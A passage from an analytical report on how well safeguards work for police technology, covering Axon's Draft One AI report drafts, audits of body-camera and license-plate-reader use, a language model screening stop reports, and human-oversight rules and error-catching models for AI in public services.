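Draft One has several features meant to make officers read and edit its drafts. One is the placeholder, a bracketed gap where the officer can add observations. Placeholders help prevent omissions by reminding the officer that the transcript lacks something. But the software can't leave a gap for a fact it has no reason to expect, such as a weapon that nobody mentioned. In an investigation published in July 2025, the EFF found that officers can also delete the placeholders quickly without adding anything.

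When officers finish a report, Draft One prompts them to sign an acknowledgement that they used the software, reviewed the report and made the necessary edits. The signature makes clear who is responsible for the contents, which could encourage careful reading. But officers can still sign after skimming the draft, without replaying the recording.

In RTI International's 2026 podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, imagined an officer under cross-examination in a homicide trial saying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

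### Deliberately inserted errors

Departments can test officers by planting errors in drafts, as researchers do. One Axon product already inserts errors into them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine mistakes remain. Suppose officers correct 60 of 100 planted errors and also correct 30 genuine ones in the same drafts. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, officers catch about 60% of genuine errors too:

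genuine errors in the drafts ≈ 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50

About 20 genuine errors would then remain in the finished reports.

The estimate can be far too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than genuine ones. Suppose the planted errors are so odd that officers remove 95% of them, but officers remove only 30 genuine errors, which is 40% of the total. The department would calculate that the drafts had contained about 32 genuine errors (30 ÷ 0.95) and that about two remained. The drafts would actually have contained 75 (30 ÷ 0.40), so 45 would remain in the reports.

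The organizer of the Carnegie Mellon project raised the concern that Axon's inserted errors may be less effective because they are unlike those AI is likely to produce, although this still needs testing. A bizarre sentence shows whether an officer read the page, but testing whether officers compare the draft with what happened requires a plausible error, such as attributing a threat to the wrong person.

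A plausible planted error that an officer misses could end up in a sworn report, so the software would have to remove it or block the report's submission. This is a practical reason to use obviously false sentences in live cases and keep subtle ones for training exercises.

These safeguards can also fail. According to documents obtained by the EFF, Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass the guardrails against submitting drafts unread. The EFF does not say how many reports officers wrote while the bug existed.

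### Keeping the first draft

A department needs the first draft to count genuine corrections, but the EFF found that Draft One did not keep it. The officer pasted the edited text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Axon's log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what they had changed.

Each additional record lets an auditor answer a harder question.

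| Records available | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Final report and Axon's log | Whether the officer used the tool and signed |
| Those records and the first draft | What the officer changed |
| All of these and the recording | Which audible or visible errors the officer fixed, missed or added |

Comparing the AI's first draft with the final report is not enough to tell whether officers corrected errors, because it only shows what they changed. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of some report narratives themselves, Fradella and White report. An officer might write very little because the draft was accurate or because they hadn't looked closely. Another might rewrite half the sentences for style and leave in a threat that nobody made. Officers who know that someone may compare the versions could make small edits just to look diligent.

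Axon discarded drafts partly for legal reasons. An Axon product manager said at a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version they type. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. It added that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report.

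The comparison with a word processor is reasonable for responsibility but works less well for evidence. An officer who signs a report answers for all of it, however they wrote it. But Axon's software, rather than the officer, writes the first version of a Draft One report, and the EFF argues that this version should count as a separate record. If it isn't saved, an officer caught in a false statement can blame the AI, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. The missing draft could also hurt an honest officer who overlooked an AI error and can't show where it came from.

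The lack of records also made it hard to find out which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because its reports contained a standard disclosure. A keyword search found more than 3,000 reports written between December 2024 and March 2025. Auditors can therefore use a disclosure meant mainly to inform courts to get a complete list of reports to sample from.

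### What California's law changes

California's SB 524 requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report and to state on the report that they used AI to write all or part of it. The law also bars vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give to the AI, according to the EFF. While the bill was before the legislature, the EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it as designed.

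Keeping the AI's draft helps only if somebody looks at it. A defense lawyer may check it in one case for changes that help a client. A police department could learn more by taking a random sample of reports, comparing each first draft and final version with the recording, and calculating what share of the drafts' errors officers had fixed.

Other places require less. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and makes officers certify that they checked them for accuracy. In Wyoming, where police in three cities were testing AI reports in August 2026, no state law required them to disclose AI use or keep the first draft, according to SmarterArticles. Prosecutors can also set expectations, as in Maricopa County, Arizona, where they emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

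There is little evidence so far that any of these features make officers edit more carefully. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for prosecutors, criticized the lack of independent evaluations of tools like Axon's. The 2026 experiment by Adams and colleagues helped fill that gap, but it compared reports written with and without AI, not AI tools with different safeguards. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues did study safeguards, with 432 participants, in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), but they examined how an AI-generated report affects people's memory and perceptions of an incident, not how officers edit.

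Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried monthly audits that compared AI-generated reports with video footage, while police in Oklahoma City compared AI-generated reports with ones written by officers. Boulder's method is better for finding false statements, because an officer's own report may also be wrong. With either method, auditors would also need the first drafts to tell how many errors officers removed.

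### The pressure to skim

Departments buy these tools to save time, but careful checking uses up some of the time saved. Axon claimed in its early marketing that Draft One would cut report-writing time by 82%, according to Adams in the RTI International podcast. For a report that normally takes an hour, that would leave about 11 minutes to read the draft, add what the camera missed and check doubtful passages, which is too little time to replay a 20-minute recording at normal speed.

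*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that Draft One saved no time. Techdirt reported that officers spent much of their time removing, fixing and adding to what the software had written. If so, the result is partly reassuring, because officers were editing the drafts. Adams cautioned that the trial was "in one agency, about one outcome at one point in time", KQED reported.

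In the later survey, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time. Adams attributed this to wishful thinking. But some of those officers may have been right, because the tool could save no time on average if some officers got faster and others got slower. It would be useful to know whether any officers who got faster also left more errors in their reports.

Even conscientious officers may check drafts less as they get used to the tool. Quinn warned on the podcast that people watch a new technology closely at first and then become complacent. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, said a polished draft can tempt an officer to think, "I just need to skim it."

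Reading a draft may also weaken the memory an officer needs to check it. Adams argued that writing is a form of thinking, and that people remember a report they wrote better than one they only reviewed. He suggested that officers start with their own notes, outline or spoken account, let the AI turn it into prose, and then edit every sentence. They could then compare the draft with an account the software had not influenced. The approach would also take up some of the time departments hope to save.

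## Logs, outside audits and penalties

A log works as a check only if someone independent reads it, knows what it should contain and can impose a consequence. In September 2026, authorities in Pinellas County, Florida, arrested a sheriff's deputy for allegedly searching a license plate database 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. The system had logged the searches, but the alleged abuse became known only after reporters noticed unusual patterns in the audit data, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm.

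### Finding what is missing

Reconciliation finds missing recordings by comparing two records of the same events, as auditors in Victoria did with dispatch and camera records. An auditor could instead take a month's arrests, remove any that the camera policy exempts, and check for a video from each officer at the time of the arrest. Someone with authority over the officers would then ask about any missing videos. Arrests are a good starting point because they always involve contact with a member of the public, whereas many dispatched jobs don't.

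The comparison can also start from the footage. When New York's police headquarters checked on southern Brooklyn, it watched videos to find stops that officers had not reported. Starting from the reports instead finds reported stops that have no video.

A stop with neither is invisible to both methods, but auditors can estimate how many there are. Suppose they find 160 stops with reports, 150 with video and 120 with both. Reports exist for 120 of the 150 stops on video, or 80%. If the same is true of all stops, the total is:

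160 ÷ 0.80 = 200

The two lists contain 190 different stops, so about ten are on neither. That estimate will be too low if officers who skip the report also tend to leave the camera off, as an officer hiding a stop would.

Reconciliation is most reliable when the officer doesn't control either list. A dispatcher creates the record of a 911 call, so the call stays on record even if the officer leaves the camera off. Stops that officers start themselves are harder to reconcile because the officer often creates both records.

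Auditors have used reconciliation to find large gaps, such as the missing recordings in Philadelphia's 22nd District. There is less evidence that reconciliation raises compliance. Between two city audits, Atlanta's police began recording far more of their dispatched calls, but they also changed their cameras.

### New Orleans under court supervision

New Orleans has had much closer outside scrutiny. In 2013, a federal judge ordered a consent decree, a binding plan to reform the police department. A monitoring team reported to the court on the department's progress. The team found that vehicle cameras required by the decree often did not work or were off, even when officers used force. According to The Lens, a local news outlet, the judge responded by holding a hearing in open court, which had become rare in the case.

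By 2023, the police department complied with 95.4% of the requirements overall in an audit of its stops, searches and arrests, and 93% of pat-downs were justified, according to its *Public Meeting Presentation* (2024). In New York, the court monitor found 76% of frisks lawful in late 2025. The two cities' reviewers may have applied different standards, so the comparison is rough.

New Orleans police carried out the 2023 audit themselves, but the monitor and the US Justice Department approved the method. The monitor also rechecked some of the work and confirmed the scores. Checks like these give outsiders a reason to trust an internal audit without repeating all of it. New Orleans supervisors also review hundreds of body-worn camera videos a month, and two other groups review footage, according to *Judge Closing Remarks*, from a court hearing on stops, searches and arrests.

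The 95.4% figure is not a camera activation rate, so it isn't comparable with the monitor's early findings about vehicle cameras. It also doesn't measure the effect of outside audits alone, because over the decade the decree combined them with changes to policy, training and supervision, any of which could have improved officers' conduct.

The monitor issued the *Final Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* in November 2025. If the department keeps auditing itself by the same method, later scores could show whether its conduct depended on outside scrutiny. But a high score would be less convincing without an outsider rechecking the work.

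### What discipline adds

Another American city had outside audits for years but disciplined almost no officers. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi studied a large police department that had agreed to monitoring after a lawsuit. Lawyers for the plaintiffs read a random sample of officers' stop reports from 2014 to 2024 and decided whether each described reasonable suspicion, the legal basis for a stop. They found it in 80.3% of stops. Among frisks that followed a lawful stop, 73.6% were justified.

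For most of that time, officers who failed to justify a stop typically faced no consequences. The department recently introduced graduated discipline, under which officers can receive retraining, then oral and written warnings, and repeat offenders can lose vacation days. Sergeants who fail to correct these officers face the same penalties. Nearly all the penalties so far have been oral warnings, and officers have lost few vacation days, if any.

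The low rates suggest that lawyers can read a department's reports for a decade without bringing it close to full compliance. But 80.3% is an average over the whole period, so compliance could have improved during that time, including after the new penalties.

The clearest evidence that discipline improves compliance comes from Southern Brooklyn, where officers reported stops more reliably once commands punished those who repeatedly failed to do so, but not after instruction and retraining alone. In Chicago, dashboard camera uploads rose after reprimands and suspensions. Senior officials in both cities were also watching more closely, which may have mattered as much as the penalties.

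A department could measure separately what training and penalties add to audits by randomly assigning its districts to three groups. All would have the same audits, but the first group would only receive the results, the second would also retrain officers, and the third would also discipline officers who repeatedly break the rules.

### Reasons for searching license plates

Automated license plate readers photograph passing cars and store each plate with a time and place. Officers can search the database to find out where a car has been, often using records from other agencies' cameras. A driver would not notice a search, so departments rely on officers to enter a reason that someone can check later.

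Many officers leave out the reason for a search. In Austin, Texas, more than 20% of license plate reader searches in the second quarter of 2024 had neither a case number nor a clear permitted reason, and the same was true in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program*. The City of Austin notes that police rules require an internal unit to audit the program every quarter. Either those audits did not happen, they missed the problem, or they found it and it continued.

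Some officers enter reasons for searches that are too vague to check. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, logged more than 6,700 searches as "investigation", according to *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams. WVTF's *Virginia police often search ALPR surveillance data for vague reasons* (2026) reported similar entries across Virginia. The leader of a lawsuit over warrantless searches in Norfolk told WVTF that officers are vague because they don't have to go to a judge.

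False reasons are the hardest to find, because they look the same as true ones until someone compares them with the case file. Some audits are too small to have much chance of catching one. In Lincoln, California, a police sergeant checked 15 random searches and concluded that all of them had a legitimate purpose, although two lacked a case or incident number (Goin (2026), in *Biannual Flock Audit*). If one search in 100 were improper, a sample of 15 would usually contain none:

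0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86

The audit would therefore miss the problem 86% of the time. The department responded to the two missing numbers by emailing staff a reminder of the policy.

Some audits find good compliance. One in Pasadena, California, found no evidence of misuse and tied the searches it reviewed to legitimate police work, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). This finding is more reassuring if the auditors checked the stated reasons for the searches against case files.

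The known cases of abuse don't show how common abuse is. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including stalking and wrongful stops, but it contains only discovered incidents, and the Institute for Justice does not say how many searches officers made in total.

### Do case numbers and menus help?

A case number makes the reason for a search much easier to check. An auditor can look up the case and see whether the officer worked on it and whether the plate appears in the file. Software could run some of these checks on every search. Without them, an officer can enter the number of an unrelated case unnoticed.

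People outside the police usually can't check log entries against case files. The ACLU of Oregon argues that nobody can realistically request the case file for every entry in an audit log. It has seen the same problem in published logs of police drone flights, where the purpose of the flight was often missing or vague. Publishing a log therefore helps most when the log itself shows the abuse, such as one officer searching for the same plate hundreds of times.

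Flock Safety, which makes a widely used plate reader system, has replaced the free-text reason with a fixed menu, according to *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, from the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. A drop in vague reasons after that change would prove little, because officers can no longer type them. An officer can choose "stolen vehicle" from a menu as easily as typing "investigation", and the chosen reason is no more likely to be true.

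A menu of approved reasons may even remove useful evidence. The EFF found that a Missouri sheriff's office had run six searches across 2,853 camera networks and given "employment" as the reason, which revealed a use unrelated to solving crimes. If the office had used a menu without that option, the employee might have picked an approved reason instead, and the searches would have looked routine.

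Have I Been Flocked also says that Flock blocks searches with problematic reasons but doesn't log the attempts, so the officer can pick another reason and try again. A supervisor would want to know about blocked searches, especially if the officer then gave a different reason. In December 2025, Flock also removed officers' names and license plates from its network audit logs, saying that this protected officers and active investigations. Someone with only these logs can no longer see that one officer keeps searching for the same plate.

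Audits can have consequences for the technology as well as for officers. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars. The department let its Flock contract expire partly for this reason, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*.

### The audit of Seattle's Real Time Crime Center

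Seattle's police had a more basic problem, because analysts could watch people without entering a reason. The city's Real Time Crime Center, which opened in 2025, gives them live and stored video from more than 500 public and private cameras. Its Axon software, Fusus, can also search for objects and clothing colors, but not very reliably, and a test search for a person in gray clothes returned a pigeon (Barnett, 2026, *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*).

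Seattle police policy forbids using the cameras for surveillance unconnected to an incident. But the city's inspector general reported in September 2026 that analysts could view a camera without entering a case number or other justification, so the department could not "prevent, control or audit" misuse. *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), an article on the activist news site Through the Static, quotes the finding. The inspector general recommended that the department require a reason by October 16.

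The inspector general also examined activity logs from 2025 and found no record of analysts sharing footage with outsiders. Because the logs cover sharing, this offers some reassurance, but it doesn't establish why analysts were watching. The inspector general and the city auditor also found problems including traffic cameras streaming to the center without authorization (Sundberg, 2026, *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*). Comparing the list of approved cameras with the list of connected ones would catch this.

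The larger audit came in November from the Policing Project at New York University. Mayor Katie Wilson had commissioned it in March, when she paused plans for more cameras. The auditors assessed risks to civil rights from the center and its police and traffic cameras. They did not assess cybersecurity or license plate readers, which the police had stopped using because of a new state law (Sundberg (2026), in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*).

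The 77-page report makes 19 recommendations and takes no position on whether the center should continue, according to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026). The auditors found a "solid foundation" but said many safeguards were vague or unwritten. The table lists some of the main problems.

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Police usually delete footage after five days, but no written rule stops them keeping it for 30 | Make the five-day limit binding |
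| Police keep footage saved as evidence indefinitely | Delete it when they no longer need it |
| Police interpret "serious and violent" crimes to include all kinds of misdemeanors | Set clear standards for using the center |
| Police may use old footage to track a person's movements without a warrant | Require a warrant except in emergencies |
| Some AI searches leave no log | Fix the logging |

An NYU audit recommended requiring warrants for Seattle police surveillance video (FOX 13 Seattle, *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video*, 2026). A warrant would be a stronger check than any log, because a judge would read the reason for a search beforehand, whereas an auditor would read it afterwards, if at all.

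The auditors also questioned the department's evidence that the center works. Police said the center had assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close ten. But Barnett reports that police counted any action by an analyst as assistance, even checking one camera and finding nothing useful. Police also said officers were three times more likely to arrest a suspect when analysts helped. This could be because analysts help more often in serious cases, which officers pursue harder anyway.

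The auditors had past ties to the people and products they were examining. Seattle's police chief resigned from the Policing Project's advisory board in March 2026, after the city chose the project for the audit. Axon funded the project's work on the company's ethics board from 2019 to 2022. The project gave up that role after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, which suggests it was willing to break with the company.

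A greater weakness was that the auditors could only make recommendations. The day after the report came out, Wilson approved the expansion and promised better logs and regular internal audits, but did not adopt the warrant requirement. She said police don't use the center to track people's past movements. A police spokesman agreed and said this was largely because following someone from camera to camera is cumbersome, so better software could remove the obstacle. No policy explicitly forbids such tracking (Barnett, in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*).

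Wilson also said that police would finish the public dashboard they had promised in 2024 and the general surveillance policy they had promised in 2025. A judge in New Orleans could summon the police to explain such a delay, but the Policing Project cannot.

### Software that reads every stop report

Outside auditors usually read only a small share of cases because lawyers are expensive. In the city that Abrams and Choi studied, the sample was 41,332 stops out of more than a million, or about 4%. An officer who made one unlawful stop a month would have only about a 39% chance of having any of them in a year's sample:

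1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39

Software could read every report. Abrams and Choi further trained Llama 3, a language model, on the lawyers' decisions. Using officers' written accounts of stops, the model agreed with the lawyers 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for law students trained for the same task.

The 87.9% is the share of all stops, lawful and unlawful, that the model classified correctly, not the share of unlawful stops it caught. Since 80.3% of stops were lawful, a program that approved every stop would score 80.3% without identifying any unlawful ones. The model's advantage over such a program is smaller for frisks, where the model scored 76.9% and approving every frisk would score 73.6%.

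In 1,000 typical stops, about 197 would be unlawful and the model would make about 121 mistakes. The model's usefulness depends on how many of those mistakes are missed unlawful stops and how many are false alarms. The table shows three possible splits.

| Unlawful stops missed | Lawful stops flagged | Share of unlawful stops caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 30 | 54% | 78% |
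| 61 | 60 | 69% | 69% |
| 31 | 90 | 84% | 65% |

Even the first split would be a large improvement on New York's supervisors, who caught at most two of every nine stops that the monitor found unlawful. But the model might do worse in New York, and across the three cases, between 22% and 35% of flags would be false accusations against an officer. A department could use flags to decide which reports a lawyer reads first, but it shouldn't discipline anyone on a flag alone.

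The lawyers' decisions are also an imperfect standard. In a separate comparison of 1,311 stops, the plaintiffs' lawyers and the city's lawyer agreed on 87.0%. Abrams and Choi infer that the model may be close to the best possible score. But lawyers on opposite sides of a case have reasons to disagree, so neutral experts might agree more often, which would leave the model more room to improve. Newer models may also do better than Llama 3.

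The model also estimates how confident it is. It was right 95% of the time on the three quarters of stops where it was most confident, and its overall accuracy implies that it was right only about 67% of the time on the rest. Lawyers could concentrate on that uncertain quarter, but there were more than a million stops in the period, so they would have to read an average of over 20,000 a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 they have been reading.

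They would also need to read some reports of stops where the model's confidence was high. Otherwise, nobody would notice its mistakes in those reports or any decline in accuracy as officers changed how they wrote. A computer should pick these reports at random, as one now does for Chicago's video reviews, so that reviewers can't choose the easy cases.

Abrams and Choi also tested whether simple rules, such as banning stops for certain reasons, could do the same job. Officers gave so many different reasons that ten or fewer rules would prevent only a small share of the unlawful stops. The trained model could identify unlawful stops while flagging far fewer lawful ones.

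### What the software can't see

A model given only the officer's account can't be used to check whether the account is true or to find stops that officers never reported. Those checks would require first reconciling the reports with other records of stops, then comparing some reports with the footage.

Officers could also learn which phrases the model accepts, and this would be easier if AI wrote their reports. Abrams and Choi suggest that tools like Draft One could supply text for a model like theirs to review. If the drafting tool had learned the usual language of reasonable suspicion, its reports might pass the review, and a false statement could go unnoticed unless a person checked the recording.

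The flags would also need to go to someone willing to act on them. Sergeants in the city already check every stop report against the same legal standard, yet the lawyers found that about one stop in five lacked reasonable suspicion. Sending the flags to those sergeants might therefore change little. New York's commands often rejected or ignored such findings, even from the department's own auditors. A central unit or outside monitor could record each flag, set a deadline for a response, and review a sample of the flags that sergeants dismiss.

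Software that reviews body-camera footage could find problems that officers leave out of their reports. Seattle police tried Truleo, a service that analyzes the audio from officers' body cameras every day. They ended the trial in 2023 because of reactions to press coverage, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the software failed. The ACLU of Washington had objected that the cameras collect a lot of information about people who aren't suspected of a crime.

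Automated review may also be inaccurate. In the test of AI systems on British police recordings, even the best overall system often attributed words to the wrong speaker. Review software that made this mistake could report an officer for an insult shouted by a resident, or miss one shouted by the officer. A fair trial would have people review a random sample of the same recordings without seeing the software's results, then count what the people and the software each missed. To find out whether the software improves officers' conduct, a department would also have to assign it to some units at random and record how supervisors responded to its flags.

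### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that these features reveal problems is much stronger than the evidence that they improve conduct, largely because departments tend to introduce several changes at once.

| Feature | Evidence that it finds problems | Evidence that it improves conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Strong. Auditors in several cities used it to find missing recordings. | Weak. Atlanta improved between audits but also changed its cameras. |
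| Machine-drawn samples | Moderate. They stop reviewers from choosing short videos or trusted officers. | Very weak. Chicago's new procedure has no measured effect yet. |
| Required fields | Moderate for missing reasons, weak for false ones. | Weak. Many Austin searches lacked a reason in both 2024 and 2025, and fixed menus can hide the problem. |
| Outside monitors | Strong. New York's monitor found far more unlawful stops than supervisors did. | Moderate. New Orleans scored well after a decade of supervision that included other reforms. |
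| Graduated discipline | None, since it depends on someone else finding the violation. | Moderate. Reporting in southern Brooklyn improved with discipline, but headquarters was also watching closely. |

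## What the police record predicts for human checks on AI

Governments now require human checks on AI across public services, but the main rules don't set how many errors a check has to catch. This matters because police supervisors in New York reviewed officers' stop reports as required and still missed most of the unlawful stops.

### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These abilities make a good check possible, but an overseer who has all of them can still approve a wrong result.

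For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system's operator can be one of the two people, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

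None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set December 2, 2027, as the start date for the category that includes police, immigration and benefits tools. Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

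US federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring for harm, operator training and an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Agencies must also provide human oversight suited to the use. The rules don't cover state and local police.

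In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. People affected by a significant decision of this kind can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could test compliance with such duties, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Only the experiments would show whether reviewers catch errors.

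### How many errors does a check stop?

A check stops an error only if somebody makes the check, detects the error and acts on it:

share of errors stopped = q × d × a

Here *q* is the chance that someone makes the check, *d* is the chance that the check detects the error, and *a* is the chance that the reviewer then acts. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the check stops 36% of errors. If the agency persuaded staff to make every required check, the figure would rise only to 45%, because reviewers would still miss half the errors they looked at.

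Police departments have had trouble with all three steps. Officers in one Philadelphia district recorded 28% of the encounters they were required to record. New York's supervisors caught at most two of every nine unlawful stops. Commands there took no action on about a third of the unlawful stops that the department's own auditors reported to them.

Multiplying average rates can make a check look more effective than it is. The calculation should use the share of the tool's errors that staff check, but a log gives the share of all cases they check. If staff skip the complicated cases, and the tool makes most of its mistakes there, the log's figure will be too high. In the invented example below, reviewers check 800 of 1,000 cases, detect half the errors in those cases and act on 90% of the errors they detect.

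| Type of case | Cases | Errors by the tool | Cases checked | Errors in checked cases | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 20 | 720 | 18 | 8.1 |
| Complicated | 200 | 80 | 80 | 32 | 14.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 50 | 22.5 |

The compliance rate is still 80%, but the check stops 22.5% of errors rather than 36%. Skipping reviews does the most damage when errors are common and easy to spot, and less when the errors in the skipped cases are so subtle that reviewers would have missed them anyway.

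Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently stops 36% of errors, 64% get past the first reviewer and 64% of those get past the second. Together they stop 59%:

1 − 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.59

If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 36%. The EU's two-person rule for face matches has this weakness if both people compare the same two photos.

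Adding a second reviewer can even reduce the share of errors stopped. Suppose each reviewer assumes that the other will be careful, and each one's chance of making the check falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Each then stops 18% of errors, and together they stop about 33%, which is less than a single reviewer with a 0.8 chance of checking would stop.

### Why a better tool may not mean fewer missed errors

Reviewers also choose how hard to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who spends as long checking an AI draft as the expected savings justify. The chance of finding an error rises with checking time, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. The best checking time is:

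checking time = κ × ln(tool's error rate ÷ threshold)

The symbol κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. The threshold is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. It equals κ divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time it takes to fix one caught in time. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

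| Tool's error rate | Checking time per draft | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Errors missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 100 | 8.5 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 10 | 8.5 | 15% |
| 0.5% | None | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Cutting the tool's error rate from 10% to 1% saves a lot of checking time but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors. A worker who believes the 10% tool has a 1% error rate would check for less than a minute and miss ten times as many errors as one who knows the true rate. These results depend on the assumed relationship between checking time and detection, but Lijo shows that overtrust doesn't make work more accurate under any such relationship.

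The model may also explain why police checks often fail. In the model, the worker considers all the harm from a missed error, but when a detective accepts a false face match, most of the harm falls on the person who goes to jail. If the reviewer personally lost only 30 minutes from a missed error, the threshold would be 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. A reviewer who considered only that loss would not check a tool that was wrong 20% of the time.

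### Three predictions

The police evidence and these models suggest when a check on AI will fail and when it will work. The last column gives a result that would count against each prediction.

| What happens to the check | Conditions that make it likely | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skip it | They must remember to start it, save time by leaving it out and face no consequence | Staff make such checks as often as ones that a system prompts and a supervisor follows up |
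| Staff make it without effect | They see only what the tool saw, or have a reason not to object | Such reviewers catch most planted errors |
| Staff make it well | They have separate information, time to use it and authority to disagree | Such reviewers catch no more planted errors than people who see only the output |

Phoenix officers recorded far more incidents once the dispatch call became their cue to start, which fits the first prediction. The evidence on facial recognition supports the second, because a detective who looks again at the same two faces learns little. English officers who could open the records behind a risk score found mistakes in the score, as the third would predict. But all three predictions draw on the police record, so this evidence isn't an independent test of them.

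### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided such a test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

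For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake. They declined the other 43% of the wrongly marked reports, even though each refusal needed approval. That figure probably overstates the share of errors they detected, because they declined 34% of all reports marked mandatory and would probably have declined many of the wrongly marked ones anyway.

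The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited. The workers had evidently noticed real signs of trouble that were not reflected in the displayed score.

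These workers had the advantages the third prediction requires. They heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages. It also can't show whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. That would be worth testing, because agencies will eventually have few staff who have worked without AI.

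The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because the county's records changed as cases developed. A later score could include facts that the tool lacked at the time of the call, and a worker who had heard those facts from the caller would appear to have corrected a software fault. This is still a useful check, but it shows that the call gave workers useful information more than it shows that they could recognize a faulty score.

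The workers also corrected individual decisions but apparently did not discover the fault itself, which was found some time after deployment. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, although they might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records. An analyst watching the pattern of overrides could have found the fault without that risk, because a sudden run of investigations in low-scored cases would have been a reason to inspect the data.

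### Judges and bail recommendations

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk tool helps judges choose between releasing an arrested person on a signature alone and requiring cash bail. The tool uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends one of the two options. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

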